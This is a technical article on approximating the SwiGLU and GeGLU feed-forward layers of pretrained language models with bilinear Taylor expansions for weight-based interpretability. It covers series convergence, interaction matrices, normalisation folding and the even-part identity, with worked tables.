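# Bilinear Taylor approximations of SwiGLU layers in pretrained language models

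## Gated and bilinear layers in language models

Most open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, use SwiGLU layers as their feed-forward layers. A SwiGLU layer computes two linear functions of its input, applies a smooth nonlinear function called the gate function to one of them, and multiplies the results. A bilinear Taylor approximation replaces the gate function with the first non-zero term of its Taylor series, which is linear. The layer then becomes bilinear, a 
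product of two linear functions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what a neural network computes from its internal parts, are interested in this approximation because they can use linear algebra to decompose a bilinear layer from its weights alone. The gate function in the original layer hinders such an analysis.

### The residual stream and its normalisation

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of d numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Every attention head and every feed-forward layer adds a vector to the stream (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*). A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the sum into a score for each possible next token. Attention moves information between positions, while feed-forward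 layers process each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Feed-forward layers typically hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026).

In most current models the feed-forward layer does not receive the stream vector h directly. A normalisation step, RMSNorm, comes first:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean(h²) + ε)

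Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, mean(h²) is the average of the squared entries, γ is a learned vector of scales, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), which writes out the architecture of DeepSeek-R1, gives the full step as h + f(RMSNorm(h)), where f is the feed-forward layer. From here on, x is the normalised vector RMSNorm(h). Without the scales γ, x would have a length close to √d whatever the length of h, so the layer's output depends on the direction of h and hardly at all on its length. The scales need no separate treatment, because one can multiply them into the weight matrices that come next.

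Some model families depart from this arrangement. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each sub-layer instead of its input, so its feed-forward layers receive the raw stream. Gemma 4 normalises both the input and the output, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), so a second input-dependent rescaling is applied to the layer's output before it reaches the stream. DeepSeek (2026) widened the stream of its V4 models to several parallel copies, but each layer still receives one mixture of these copies, a vector of d numbers, so the formulas below apply unchanged.

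### Three projections and a gate

The gate projection W_g and the up projection W_u each turn x into a longer vector with d_ff entries. The down projection W_d brings the result back to d entries:

f(x) = W_d(SiLU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

This is the SwiGLU layer. SiLU acts on each entry separately and belongs to the Swish family, Swish_β(z) = z·sigmoid(βz), with β = 1. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), rises from 0 to 1 as its argument t grows. A GeGLU layer has the same form with a different gate function:

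f(x) = W_d(GELU(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), with GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A bilinear layer has no gate function at all:

f(x) = W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x)

A neuron is one hidden unit of the layer, made up of one row w_g of the gate projection, one row w_u of the up projection and one column w_d of the down projection. In a SwiGLU layer it contributes SiLU(w_g·x)(w_u·x)w_d to the output, where z = w_g·x is its gate pre-activation. The neuron is almost bilinear at z = 5, where SiLU(z) is about 4.97, and nearly off at z = −5, where SiLU(z) is about −0.03. SiLU changes gradually between these two regimes, with values of about 0.73 at z = 1 and −0.27 at z = −1. GELU changes somewhat faster, with values of about 0.84 at z = 1 and −0.16 at z = −1.

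Gemma's code uses an approximation to GELU that has the same form as SiLU. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) writes both functions as (z/2)[1 + tanh(a)], where a is z/2 for SiLU and √(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³) for Gemma's GELU.

### Which models use which gate

Llama's feed-forward layer is the common pattern. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined the reference code of 164 language-model architectures in Hugging Face's transformers library and found that 47 take at least one core block from Llama. The count partly reflects the library's practice of writing new models as edits of older ones, as Türkoğlu points out, so it measures shared code rather than design influence. In a line-by-line comparison of five models, Qwen3, Mistral and OLMo 2 differ from Llama in their attention or in the placement of the normalisation,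 and only Gemma changes the gate.

Several recent language models use SwiGLU. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists it for the dense models, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as SwiGLU models. The Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 baselines in *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also use it. For Gemma 4, Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* configuration has approximate GELU as the default gate function, and NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma4 provider* specifies a gated layer without bias terms. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained further from V3, uses SwiGLU. DeepSeek-V4 probably does too, because it keeps V3's settings except where its report specifies otherwise.

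NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 models are an exception because they use a squared ReLU, max(0, z)², without a SwiGLU gate. *Training nGPT* (2026) adopted that design for comparability, then tested SwiGLU against it. SwiGLU lowered training loss by up to 1% but ran up to 5% slower.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward layers. Gemma 4 31B is the highest-placed open-weight model without this design in the June 2026 ranking that Google DeepMind reproduces. If the experts are gated layers, the formulas hold for each expert separately, but a description of the whole block must also include the router.

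### Why the gate function blocks weight analysis

Suppose that x = ap + bq, where p and q are feature directions (directions in the stream that stand for something, such as "this text is French") and a and b are their strengths. Then w_g·x and w_u·x are each the sum of a term in a and a term in b, but SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. As a power series, the neuron's output contains a², ab and b², plus infinitely many higher-order terms such as a²b and a²b³. A real input has many active features at once, and how strongly any two of them interact depends on all the others. The joint effect of p and q is therefore not a fixed number that can be computed from the weights.

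Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, describes a circularity in explaining layers with an elementwise activation function σ. Such a layer multiplies each pre-activation z by σ(z)/z, and this factor determines which output features appear. In general, one can find the factor only by running the input through σ, which is the computation one wanted to explain. Sharkey was discussing ordinary layers with one input matrix, but SwiGLU layers have the same problem because they multiply w_u·x by SiLU(w_g·x). In a bilinear layer, the factor is w_g·x, which is linear in the input.

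The gate function also ties the analysis to individual neurons. If R is a rotation of the hidden vector, SiLU(Rz) is not R·SiLU(z), so an analyst cannot switch to more convenient hidden coordinates and keep the same function. This restriction matters because a neuron may not correspond to a single feature. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by assigning features to overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

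Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu show that gated models can still be studied neuron by neuron, within limits. In instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, they selected neurons and other directions by the tokens their output weights promote or suppress, and tested them on a true-or-false task. A single Llama neuron accounted for 52.7% of the model's total effect on the verdict. Other directions whose tokens were equally easy to interpret had no effect or worked against the verdict, and only interventions on the running model could distinguish them. The alignment between one neuron's output weights and a later direction's input weights predicted how strongly the two were coupled (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model), but not the sign of the coupling.

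### The bilinear layer as a quadratic form

Without the gate function the hidden units can simply be summed away. Take an output direction u, a vector in the layer's output space along which to measure its output; the unembedding vector of a token is one possible choice. For a bilinear layer,

uᵀf(x) = Σₙ cₙ(w_g,n·x)(w_u,n·x), with cₙ = u·w_d,n

where n runs over the neurons. Each product of two dot products equals xᵀ(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ)x. The whole sum is therefore xᵀMx, with M = Σₙ cₙ w_g,n w_u,nᵀ, a quadratic form in x.

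Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that half of M is redundant. Split it into a symmetric part Q = (M + Mᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (M − Mᵀ)/2. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Only Q, the interaction matrix, affects the output:

uᵀf(x) = xᵀQx

For example, suppose a single neuron has two inputs, with w_g = (1, 2), w_u = (3, −1) and c = 1. The product (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ − x₂) is 3x₁² + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₂², so Q has 3 and −2 on its diagonal and 2.5 in both other places. The coefficient 5 is the sum of 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · (−1) = −1, which come from different pairs of gate and up weights, and Q depends only on that sum.

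The gate and up projections are interchangeable in a bilinear layer but not in a SwiGLU layer. For example, if w_g·x = −3 and w_u·x = 2, the bilinear product is −6 whichever row is the gate. A SwiGLU neuron applies SiLU to the gate value before multiplying, so its output is −0.28, or −5.28 if the two rows are swapped.

If x is a sum of feature directions pⱼ with strengths aⱼ, the output along u is the sum of aⱼaₖ·pⱼᵀQpₖ over all pairs. The coefficient pⱼᵀQpₖ depends only on the weights and the two directions, whereas a gated layer has no such fixed coefficient for each pair. Bias terms would add linear and constant parts, which Pearce and colleagues absorb by appending a constant 1 to the input. When the normalisation is included, with γ folded into the weights and ε ignored, the output in terms of the raw stream h is d·hᵀQh/‖h‖², a quadratic form divided by the squared length of h.

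Stacking the interaction matrices of all d output coordinates gives the bilinear tensor, a third-order array (one with three indices) with entries B_kij:

f(x)_k = Σᵢⱼ B_kij xᵢxⱼ

B_kij is the weight of input pair (i, j) in output coordinate k, and the interaction matrix Q for any direction u is the sum of the slices B_k weighted by the entries of u. The tensor is large. The 360-million-parameter Llama-style model in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) has d = 1,024 and d_ff = 3,072, so each of its feed-forward layers has about 9.4 million weights, while the tensor of a bilinear layer of that shape would have over a billion entries. In practice, one computes Q for a chosen direction directly from the layer's three weight matrices, which requires storing only about a million entries for Q.

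An eigendecomposition of Q would express the output along u as a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x)², where the vᵢ are orthogonal input directions. If a few eigenvalues λᵢ were much larger than the rest, their directions would account for most of the output along u.

### Origins

Dauphin and colleagues introduced gated linear units in 2016, with a sigmoid as the gate function. They also suggested leaving the function out, and credited the resulting bilinear layer to Mnih and Hinton (2007). The versions in use today come from Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Shazeer trained a 12-layer encoder-decoder model to fill in missing spans of text, varying only the feed-forward layer. Gated layers have three matrices where the older design has two, so Shazeer cut their hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out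 text (lower is better) was as follows.

| Feed-forward layer | Gated | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | no | 1.679 |
| ReLU | no | 1.677 |
| GLU (sigmoid gate) | yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | yes, no gate function | 1.648 |
| ReGLU (ReLU gate) | yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | yes | 1.636 |
| GeGLU | yes | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the multiplication itself. But each figure comes from a single full-length run. In shorter repeated runs, the losses of a given layer varied with a standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.010, so the gap of 0.012 between bilinear and SwiGLU is not large by comparison. Shazeer did not explain why gating helps.

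In a 2023 note, Sharkey proposed using bilinear layers to make models easier to interpret. The note derives the layer's tensor form and uses it to write a one-layer transformer, including both attention and the feed-forward layer, as a sum of separate paths from input to output. Earlier work had done this only for models without feed-forward layers. Sharkey noted that bilinear layers were known to achieve competitive losses only at about 120 million parameters.

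Shazeer's bilinear model was trained without a gate function, whereas pretrained Llama and Gemma models learned their weights with one. Shazeer's losses therefore do not measure how much removing the gate function after training degrades a model. A bilinear approximation of a pretrained gated layer raises two questions: how much of the layer's computation it preserves, and whether its eigenvectors describe the original model.

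## From the Swish gate's Taylor series to a bilinear layer

A Taylor series represents a smooth function near a chosen point as a sum of powers, with coefficients set by the function's derivatives there. Expanding the gate function about z = 0 gives the linear-gate approximation as the first term, and the later terms are what the approximation leaves out.

### The series for SiLU, Swish and GELU

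The sigmoid is a rescaled hyperbolic tangent: sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½tanh(z/2). The series for tanh is t − t³/3 + 2t⁵/15 − …, so setting t = z/2 gives

sigmoid(z) = 1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …

Multiplying by z gives the series for the gate:

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + z⁶/480 − …

For general β, Swish_β(z) equals SiLU(βz)/β, and therefore

Swish_β(z) = z/2 + βz²/4 − β³z⁴/48 + β⁵z⁶/480 − …

The first term does not depend on β. At β = 0, the sigmoid is ½ everywhere and the gate is exactly z/2. A larger β makes the gate curve more sharply around zero.

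For GELU, integrating the series of the normal density gives Φ(z) = 1/2 + (z − z³/6 + z⁵/40 − …)/√(2π), and so

GELU(z) = z/2 + z²/√(2π) − z⁴/(6√(2π)) + z⁶/(40√(2π)) − …

GELU's quadratic coefficient is about 0.399, compared with 0.25 for SiLU, so GELU departs from the line z/2 sooner. Gemma's tanh version of GELU has the same linear and quadratic coefficients, but its fourth-order coefficient is −0.0668 instead of −0.0665.

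Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, a method for running models on encrypted data, point out that each of these gates has the form z·g(z) with g(−z) = 1 − g(z). Setting z = 0 gives g(0) = ½, which is the slope of z·g(z) at zero, so every gate's series starts with z/2. The same symmetry makes the gate's odd part exactly z/2, so the series have no terms in z³ or z⁵.

The original gated linear unit uses a sigmoid gate, whose Taylor series at zero starts with the constant ½, so the lowest-order approximation of that layer is ½W_d W_u x, which is linear in x rather than bilinear. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no Taylor series there.

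### Where the series converges

SiLU is smooth on the whole real line, but its Taylor series around zero converges only for |z| < π because the function has poles in the complex plane. By the Cauchy–Hadamard theorem, as stated in *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026), a Taylor series converges up to the distance of the nearest point where the function fails to be analytic, and diverges beyond it. The sigmoid's denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is zero at ±iπ, ±3iπ and so on, as *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) also shows. The factor z in SiLU is not zero at these points, so it cannot cancel the poles. For Swish_β, the poles lie at odd multiples of iπ/β, by the same calculation as in *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026), so the radius of convergence is π/β.

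The limit is also visible without complex numbers. Li and colleagues use a classical expansion that, written for z, reads

SiLU(z) = z/2 + Σₙ 2z²/(z² + π²(2n + 1)²), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

Every fraction is finite for all real z, but the power series of the n = 0 fraction is geometric with ratio −z²/π², so it diverges once |z| exceeds π. This fraction accounts for nearly all of the higher coefficients, so from the fourth-order term onwards, each term is about (z/π)² times as large as the one before, with the opposite sign. That ratio is about 0.4 at z = 2 and 1.6 at z = 4.

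Exact GELU's Taylor series converges for every z, because Φ is the integral of a function that is finite throughout the complex plane and so GELU has no poles. Gemma's tanh version has poles where the argument of tanh, √(2/π)(z + 0.044715z³), equals ±iπ/2. The nearest are at |z| ≈ 2.83, which makes the radius of convergence slightly smaller than SiLU's. Sao ranks tanh-based gates below SiLU because the nearest pole of tanh is at distance π/2, but that distance applies to the argument of tanh rather than to z.

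The table compares SiLU with its series cut off after the first-, second- and fourth-order terms.

| z | SiLU(z) | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.67 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| −4 | −0.07 | −2.00 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

Even at z = 0.5, the first-order approximation z/2 is 20% too low. Higher-order terms reduce the error at z = ±2 but increase it at z = ±4, from 1.93 at first order to 2.07 at second order and 3.26 at fourth. The quadratic term reduces the error only up to |z| ≈ 3.83. For z below −2, the second-order approximation also has the wrong sign, so a neuron that should be nearly off makes a sizeable contribution in the wrong direction.

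A short Taylor series can be inaccurate even if the full series converges everywhere. The series for exact GELU does, but at z = 4 its fourth-order truncation gives −8.64, while the true value is 4.00. The radius of convergence determines whether adding terms will eventually help. Swish's first-order approximation, z/2, is well defined even outside that radius and has to be judged by its error.

The blogger guydar's *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* writes a SwiGLU neuron as a bilinear neuron multiplied by sigmoid(w_g·x). The linear-gate approximation's error comes from fixing this factor at ½. This halves the neuron's output when its gate is fully open, and when the gate is shut, the neuron still produces half of the bilinear output instead of almost nothing.

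### Substituting the series into the layer

Inserting the SiLU series into the SwiGLU layer, with powers taken entry by entry, gives

f(x) = ½W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x) + ¼W_d((W_g x)² ⊙ W_u x) − (1/48)W_d((W_g x)⁴ ⊙ W_u x) + …

The first term is the linear-gate approximation, a bilinear layer with a factor of ½. The second is a cubic layer with a factor of ¼. For each output, it has a weight for every triple of input coordinates, so storing the weights would require a fourth-order array. The later terms have degrees 5, 7 and so on, because the up projection adds one to the degree of each gate term. In a GeGLU layer, the factor of ½ stays the same and the ¼ becomes 1/√(2π).

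The full series for a layer is guaranteed to converge at an input only if every neuron's gate pre-activation is smaller than π in absolute value. This condition is stricter than the one for a single neuron because a layer has thousands of neurons.

The expansion has no constant term and no term linear in x, so the bilinear term is the leading term near x = 0. *Dead Directions* (2026) gives a simple example in which all three projections are diagonal, with ones on the diagonal except for a last entry t. When t is small, the layer maps the last input coordinate x_d to about ½t³x_d². Each of the three projections contributes a factor t, the gate and up projections each contribute a factor x_d, and SiLU contributes the ½. The exact output is t³x_d²·sigmoid(t·x_d), so the approximation is accurate when t·x_d is close to zero.

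### Expanding about a typical value instead of zero

If a neuron's gate pre-activation usually stays near some value m other than zero, one can linearise its gate there. Let σ stand for the gate function, SiLU or GELU, and σ′ and σ″ for its first and second derivatives. Near m,

σ(z) ≈ σ′(m)z + [σ(m) − mσ′(m)]

For SiLU, the slope is σ′(m) = sigmoid(m) + m·sigmoid(m)(1 − sigmoid(m)), and the constant in square brackets simplifies to −m²·sigmoid(m)(1 − sigmoid(m)). Ayena (2025), in *Approximation with SiLU Networks*, gives the coefficients of all orders for an expansion about any point. The distance from m to the nearest pole is √(m² + π²), so moving the expansion point away from zero also widens the range of convergence.

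Multiplying the linearised gate by w_u·x gives a product of two linear functions, as before, plus the constant times w_u·x, so the layer becomes bilinear plus linear. The linear part acts like a bias on the gate projection, and appending a constant 1 to the input absorbs it. The larger change is that each neuron now has its own weight σ′(m) in the interaction matrix, whereas expansion at zero gives every neuron a weight of ½. The weight is 1.09 at m = 2 and −0.09 at m = −2. It is negative when m is below about −1.28, where SiLU has its minimum. The slope of SiLU never exceeds 1.1, a bound that *Spike No More* (2023) uses in its study of training stability, and by symmetry it never falls below −0.1.

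These weights can change the eigenvectors as well as the overall scale. If half of a layer's gate inputs were usually near 2 and the other half near −2, the neurons near −2 would contribute almost nothing to the interaction matrix, whereas expansion at zero counts both halves equally. But finding the typical values requires running the model on data, while expansion at zero needs only the model's parameters.

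### Expanding the whole layer

A different calculation treats the layer as one function of x and expands it to second order about a typical input x̄. Along an output direction u,

uᵀf(x) ≈ uᵀf(x̄) + uᵀJ(x̄)(x − x̄) + ½(x − x̄)ᵀH(x̄)(x − x̄)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives:

J(x̄) = W_d[diag(σ′(W_g x̄) ⊙ W_u x̄)W_g + diag(σ(W_g x̄))W_u]

The first part of the layer's derivative describes how the output changes when the gates change, and the second part describes how it changes when the gates stay fixed and the up projection changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses the same two parts to estimate how strongly a layer amplifies small disturbances.

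H is the Hessian of uᵀf, the matrix of second derivatives. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* derives it for each output coordinate. With cₙ = u·w_d,n as before, it is

H(x̄) = Σₙ cₙ[σ′(w_g,n·x̄)(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ + w_u,n w_g,nᵀ) + σ″(w_g,n·x̄)(w_u,n·x̄)w_g,n w_g,nᵀ]

The σ′ term pairs each neuron's gate row with its up row, as in a bilinear layer. The σ″ term pairs the gate row with itself, and it comes from the curvature of the gate. No term pairs the up row with itself, because the layer is linear in W_u x. *Loop-μP* (2026) gives the second derivatives:

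SiLU″(z) = ¼sech²(z/2)(2 − z·tanh(z/2)) and GELU″(z) = (2 − z²)φ(z)

where φ is the normal density. SiLU's curvature is ½ at zero, reaches zero at |z| ≈ 2.4 and is slightly negative beyond. A neuron far into saturation therefore contributes to H almost as a bilinear neuron would if its gate is open, and hardly at all if it is shut.

At x̄ = 0 the second-order expansion of the layer coincides with the linear-gate approximation. The output and the Jacobian are both zero there, σ′(0) is ½, and the σ″ term vanishes because its factor w_u,n·x̄ is zero. This leaves H(0) = Σₙ ½cₙ(w_g,n w_u,nᵀ + w_u,n w_g,nᵀ), which is exactly the interaction matrix Q of the bilinear layer with the same weights, so the expansion is ½xᵀQx. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) refers to interaction matrices as Hessians, which is correct up to a factor of 2, since the Hessian of the bilinear layer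 is 2Q at every input.

The two methods give different approximations when the expansion point x̄ is not zero. Let a neuron's gate and up values be m and p at the typical input x̄, and z and q at the actual input. Linearising the gate at m approximates σ(z)q by [σ(m) + σ′(m)(z − m)]q. Expanding the whole neuron to second order adds the term ½σ″(m)p(z − m)², which depends on p, the up value at the typical input.

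For example, a SwiGLU neuron with m = 1 and p = 2 might receive two inputs whose gate values are 3 and −1, which lie 2 above and 2 below m.

| Gate and up values at the input | True output | Gate linearised at 0 | Gate linearised at m | Neuron expanded about x̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 3, q = 2.5 | 7.14 | 3.75 | 6.47 | 7.68 |
| z = −1, q = 2 | −0.54 | −1.00 | −2.25 | −1.04 |

For the first input, both expansions about the typical value are much more accurate than z/2. For the second, linearising at m is the least accurate of the three, because it extends the steep slope at m = 1 into a region where SiLU flattens out. A typical value is a good expansion point only if the gate stays near it, so no single point works well for a neuron whose gate is open for some inputs and shut for others.

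Two other interpretability methods linearise more than the gate, and neither produces a bilinear layer. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, fixes the gate's output at its value for one particular input. The layer then becomes a linear map that reproduces the original output exactly at that input, but every input needs its own map. *Observable Propagation* (2023) replaces whole feed-forward layers with their first-order Taylor approximations and studies the gradients as feature vectors. For a gated layer without biases, a first-order expansion at zero would be useless because the Jacobian there is zero.

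### The normalisation step

RMSNorm outputs x = γ ⊙ x̂, where x̂ is the normalised vector before scaling and γ holds the learned scales. Then W_g x = (W_g diag(γ))x̂, and the same holds for W_u. Multiplying column j of both matrices by γⱼ therefore moves the scales from the normalisation step into the weights without changing the layer's output. *Reducing Fine-Tuning Memory Overhead by Approximate and Memory-Sharing Backpropagation* (2024) writes out this merger for a general linear layer. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, performs the equivalent step by default when it loads a model, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

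Folding is exact, but it changes the interaction matrix from Q to diag(γ)·Q·diag(γ), whose eigenvectors are generally neither those of Q nor simple rescalings of them. An analyst should fold before computing eigenvectors, because x̂ has the same length for every token and x does not. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the step before scaling as a projection onto the sphere of radius √d, and unequal scales then stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid.

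Every x̂ the layer receives has length √d, so the usual justification for a Taylor approximation, that the input is close to the expansion point x = 0, does not apply. An individual gate pre-activation z can still be small. It equals √d·‖w_g‖·cos θ, where w_g is the folded gate row and θ is its angle to x̂, so z is near zero when w_g is short or nearly perpendicular to x̂.

As a rough example, suppose that d = 4,096 and that the entries of a folded gate row have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the row's length is about 1.28. For inputs in random directions, z also has a typical size of 1.28, well inside the radius of convergence, but an input fully aligned with the row would give z ≈ 82. Trained rows and real inputs are not random, so finding where z falls between these extremes requires measurement.

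Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, warn against treating Swish and GELU as if they were ReLU, because they found neurons for which weakly negative gate values clearly mattered. Such a value reverses the sign of the neuron's contribution. The linear gate preserves this reversal, which ReLU would remove, but exaggerates its size. At z = −0.5, the linear gate gives −0.25, while SiLU gives −0.19.

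*Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."* considers the opposite limit, in which inputs grow without bound and every sigmoid tends to 0 or 1. In this limit, for any direction that produces a strong output in the bilinear layer, either that direction or its negative produces at least half as strong an output in the SwiGLU layer, relative to the squared length of the input. Most architectures with these layers cannot reach this limit either because, as guydar acknowledges, they do not let the input grow in this way. In OLMo 2, however, the feed-forward layers read the raw stream, so z does grow in proportion to the stream's length.

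With the input's length fixed, the accuracy of the Taylor approximation depends on the size of the gate weights, much as it ordinarily depends on the size of the input. Multiplying W_g by a number t and dividing W_u by t leaves a bilinear layer unchanged, but turns the SwiGLU layer into the same layer with Swish_t as its gate. As t goes to zero, the SwiGLU layer approaches the linear-gate approximation. Training sets the length of each gate row, which determines how nonlinear the neuron's gate is over the inputs it receives.

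## What the bilinear term captures exactly

For a SwiGLU layer without biases, the linear-gate approximation keeps only the bilinear term of the layer's Taylor expansion, and its value at x equals the average of the layer's true outputs at x and −x. This holds for inputs of any size, even though SiLU's Taylor series converges only for gate pre-activations below π in absolute value. The average is the layer's even part, so the approximation's error is the layer's odd part.

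### Proof of the identity

A function is even if its output is the same at x and −x, and odd if its output changes sign. Any function f is the sum of an even part, (f(x) + f(−x))/2, and an odd part, (f(x) − f(−x))/2.

Because sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1,

SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z·sigmoid(z) + z·sigmoid(−z) = z

The same argument works for GELU, since Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. It also works for Gemma's tanh version, (z/2)[1 + tanh(a)], because a changes sign with z and the two tanh terms cancel.

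Changing the sign of x changes the signs of both W_g x and W_u x, so

f(−x) = −W_d(SiLU(−W_g x) ⊙ W_u x)

Adding f(x) gives

f(x) + f(−x) = W_d([SiLU(W_g x) − SiLU(−W_g x)] ⊙ W_u x) = W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x)

Halving both sides of the equation shows that the even part of the layer equals the linear-gate approximation. The layer's Taylor expansion has the same structure, since its terms have degrees 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and only the degree-2 term is even. The proof holds for every x, including where the expansion does not converge.

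The gate's odd part, z/2, ends up in the layer's even part because the neuron multiplies it by the up value w_u·x, which is also odd. The gate's even part ends up in the layer's odd part in the same way. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* gives the formula for a SwiGLU layer:

(f(x) − f(−x))/2 = ½W_d(h(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), with h(z) = z·tanh(z/2)

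For a GeGLU layer, h(z) is z(2Φ(z) − 1). When z is small, SiLU's h(z) is close to z²/2, which gives the cubic term of the Taylor expansion. When |z| is large, h(z) is close to |z|, so the odd part grows as fast as the even part.

The proof does not require a smooth gate. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) calls an activation function even-linear if it is the sum of an even function and a multiple of z. ReLU, one of the paper's examples, has no Taylor series at zero, but ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the even part of a ReGLU layer is also ½W_d(W_g x ⊙ W_u x). Layers with the same weights and a SiLU, GELU or ReLU gate would therefore have the same even part and differ only in their odd parts.

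The even part of the layer's output along a direction u equals ½xᵀQx, where Q is the interaction matrix for u in the bilinear layer with the same weights. Each pair of feature directions therefore has a fixed coefficient in the even part. The full layer has no such coefficients, because in the odd part the joint effect of two features depends on the rest of the input.

### A neuron with two inputs

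A SwiGLU neuron with w_g = (1, 0) and w_u = (0, 1) outputs SiLU(x₁)x₂ along its output direction. Its linear-gate approximation is ½x₁x₂.

| Input | True output | Linear-gate approximation | True output minus approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.094 | 0.125 | −0.031 |
| (3, 3) | 8.57 | 4.50 | 4.07 |
| (−3, −3) | 0.43 | 4.50 | −4.07 |

At (3, 3) the gate is open and the true output is 8.57, so the approximation of 4.5 is about half of the true value. At (−3, −3) the gate is nearly shut and the true output is 0.43, so the approximation, which is again 4.5, is more than ten times too large. The average over the two inputs is still exactly right, because the true outputs add up to 9.

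For any single SwiGLU neuron, the error is tanh(|z|/2) times as large as the approximation. This ratio is about 0.24 at |z| = 0.5 and 0.91 at |z| = 3, and it never reaches 1, so the neuron's odd part (the error) is never larger than its even part (the approximation).

The approximation's error at x is half the difference between the layer's outputs at x and −x, so an analyst can measure it in a trained layer without building the approximation.

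### Inputs distributed symmetrically about zero

Suppose that x and −x are equally likely. Let e and o be the even and odd parts of the layer's output along some output direction. The product e(x)o(x) changes sign with x, so it averages to zero. For any even function g, the mean squared error then splits into two terms:

mean of (f − g)² = mean of (e − g)² + mean of o²

The second term does not depend on g, and the first is zero when g = e. Quadratic forms are even, so none fits the layer better in least squares than the linear-gate approximation. Adding a constant cannot help either, because constants are also even. A linear term may help, because it is odd and could fit some of o, but including one does not change the best quadratic part.

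A similar result holds for the worst case, with no assumption about how likely each input is. An even function gives the same value at x and −x, while the true outputs differ by 2o(x), so its error at one of the two points is at least |o(x)|. The linear-gate approximation has exactly this error at both points, so no even function has a smaller worst-case error on the pair. Li and colleagues prove a related theorem for the gate alone. On an interval symmetric about zero, fixing a polynomial's odd part at z/2 does not increase the smallest worst-case error achievable at any given degree of 2 or more.

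Symmetry also limits how much the approximation can lose for one neuron. Let q be the up value w_u·x. Along the neuron's output direction, the even part is ½zq, which the approximation keeps, and the odd part is ½h(z)q. The mean square of the output is the sum of the mean squares of the two parts, and the odd part is never larger in magnitude than the even part, so the approximation keeps at least half of the neuron's mean square.

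The exact share depends on how z is distributed. If z has a symmetric distribution and is independent of q, then q drops out of the calculation:

share kept = mean of z² / (mean of z² + mean of h(z)²)

Numerical integration for a Gaussian z with mean zero gives the following shares.

| Standard deviation of z | SwiGLU neuron | GeGLU neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | 59% |
| 2 | 57% | 52% |

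GeGLU neurons lose more at the same standard deviation because GELU departs from z/2 sooner. A ReGLU neuron keeps exactly 50% at any standard deviation because its h(z) is |z|. SiLU and GELU approach this limit as their inputs grow.

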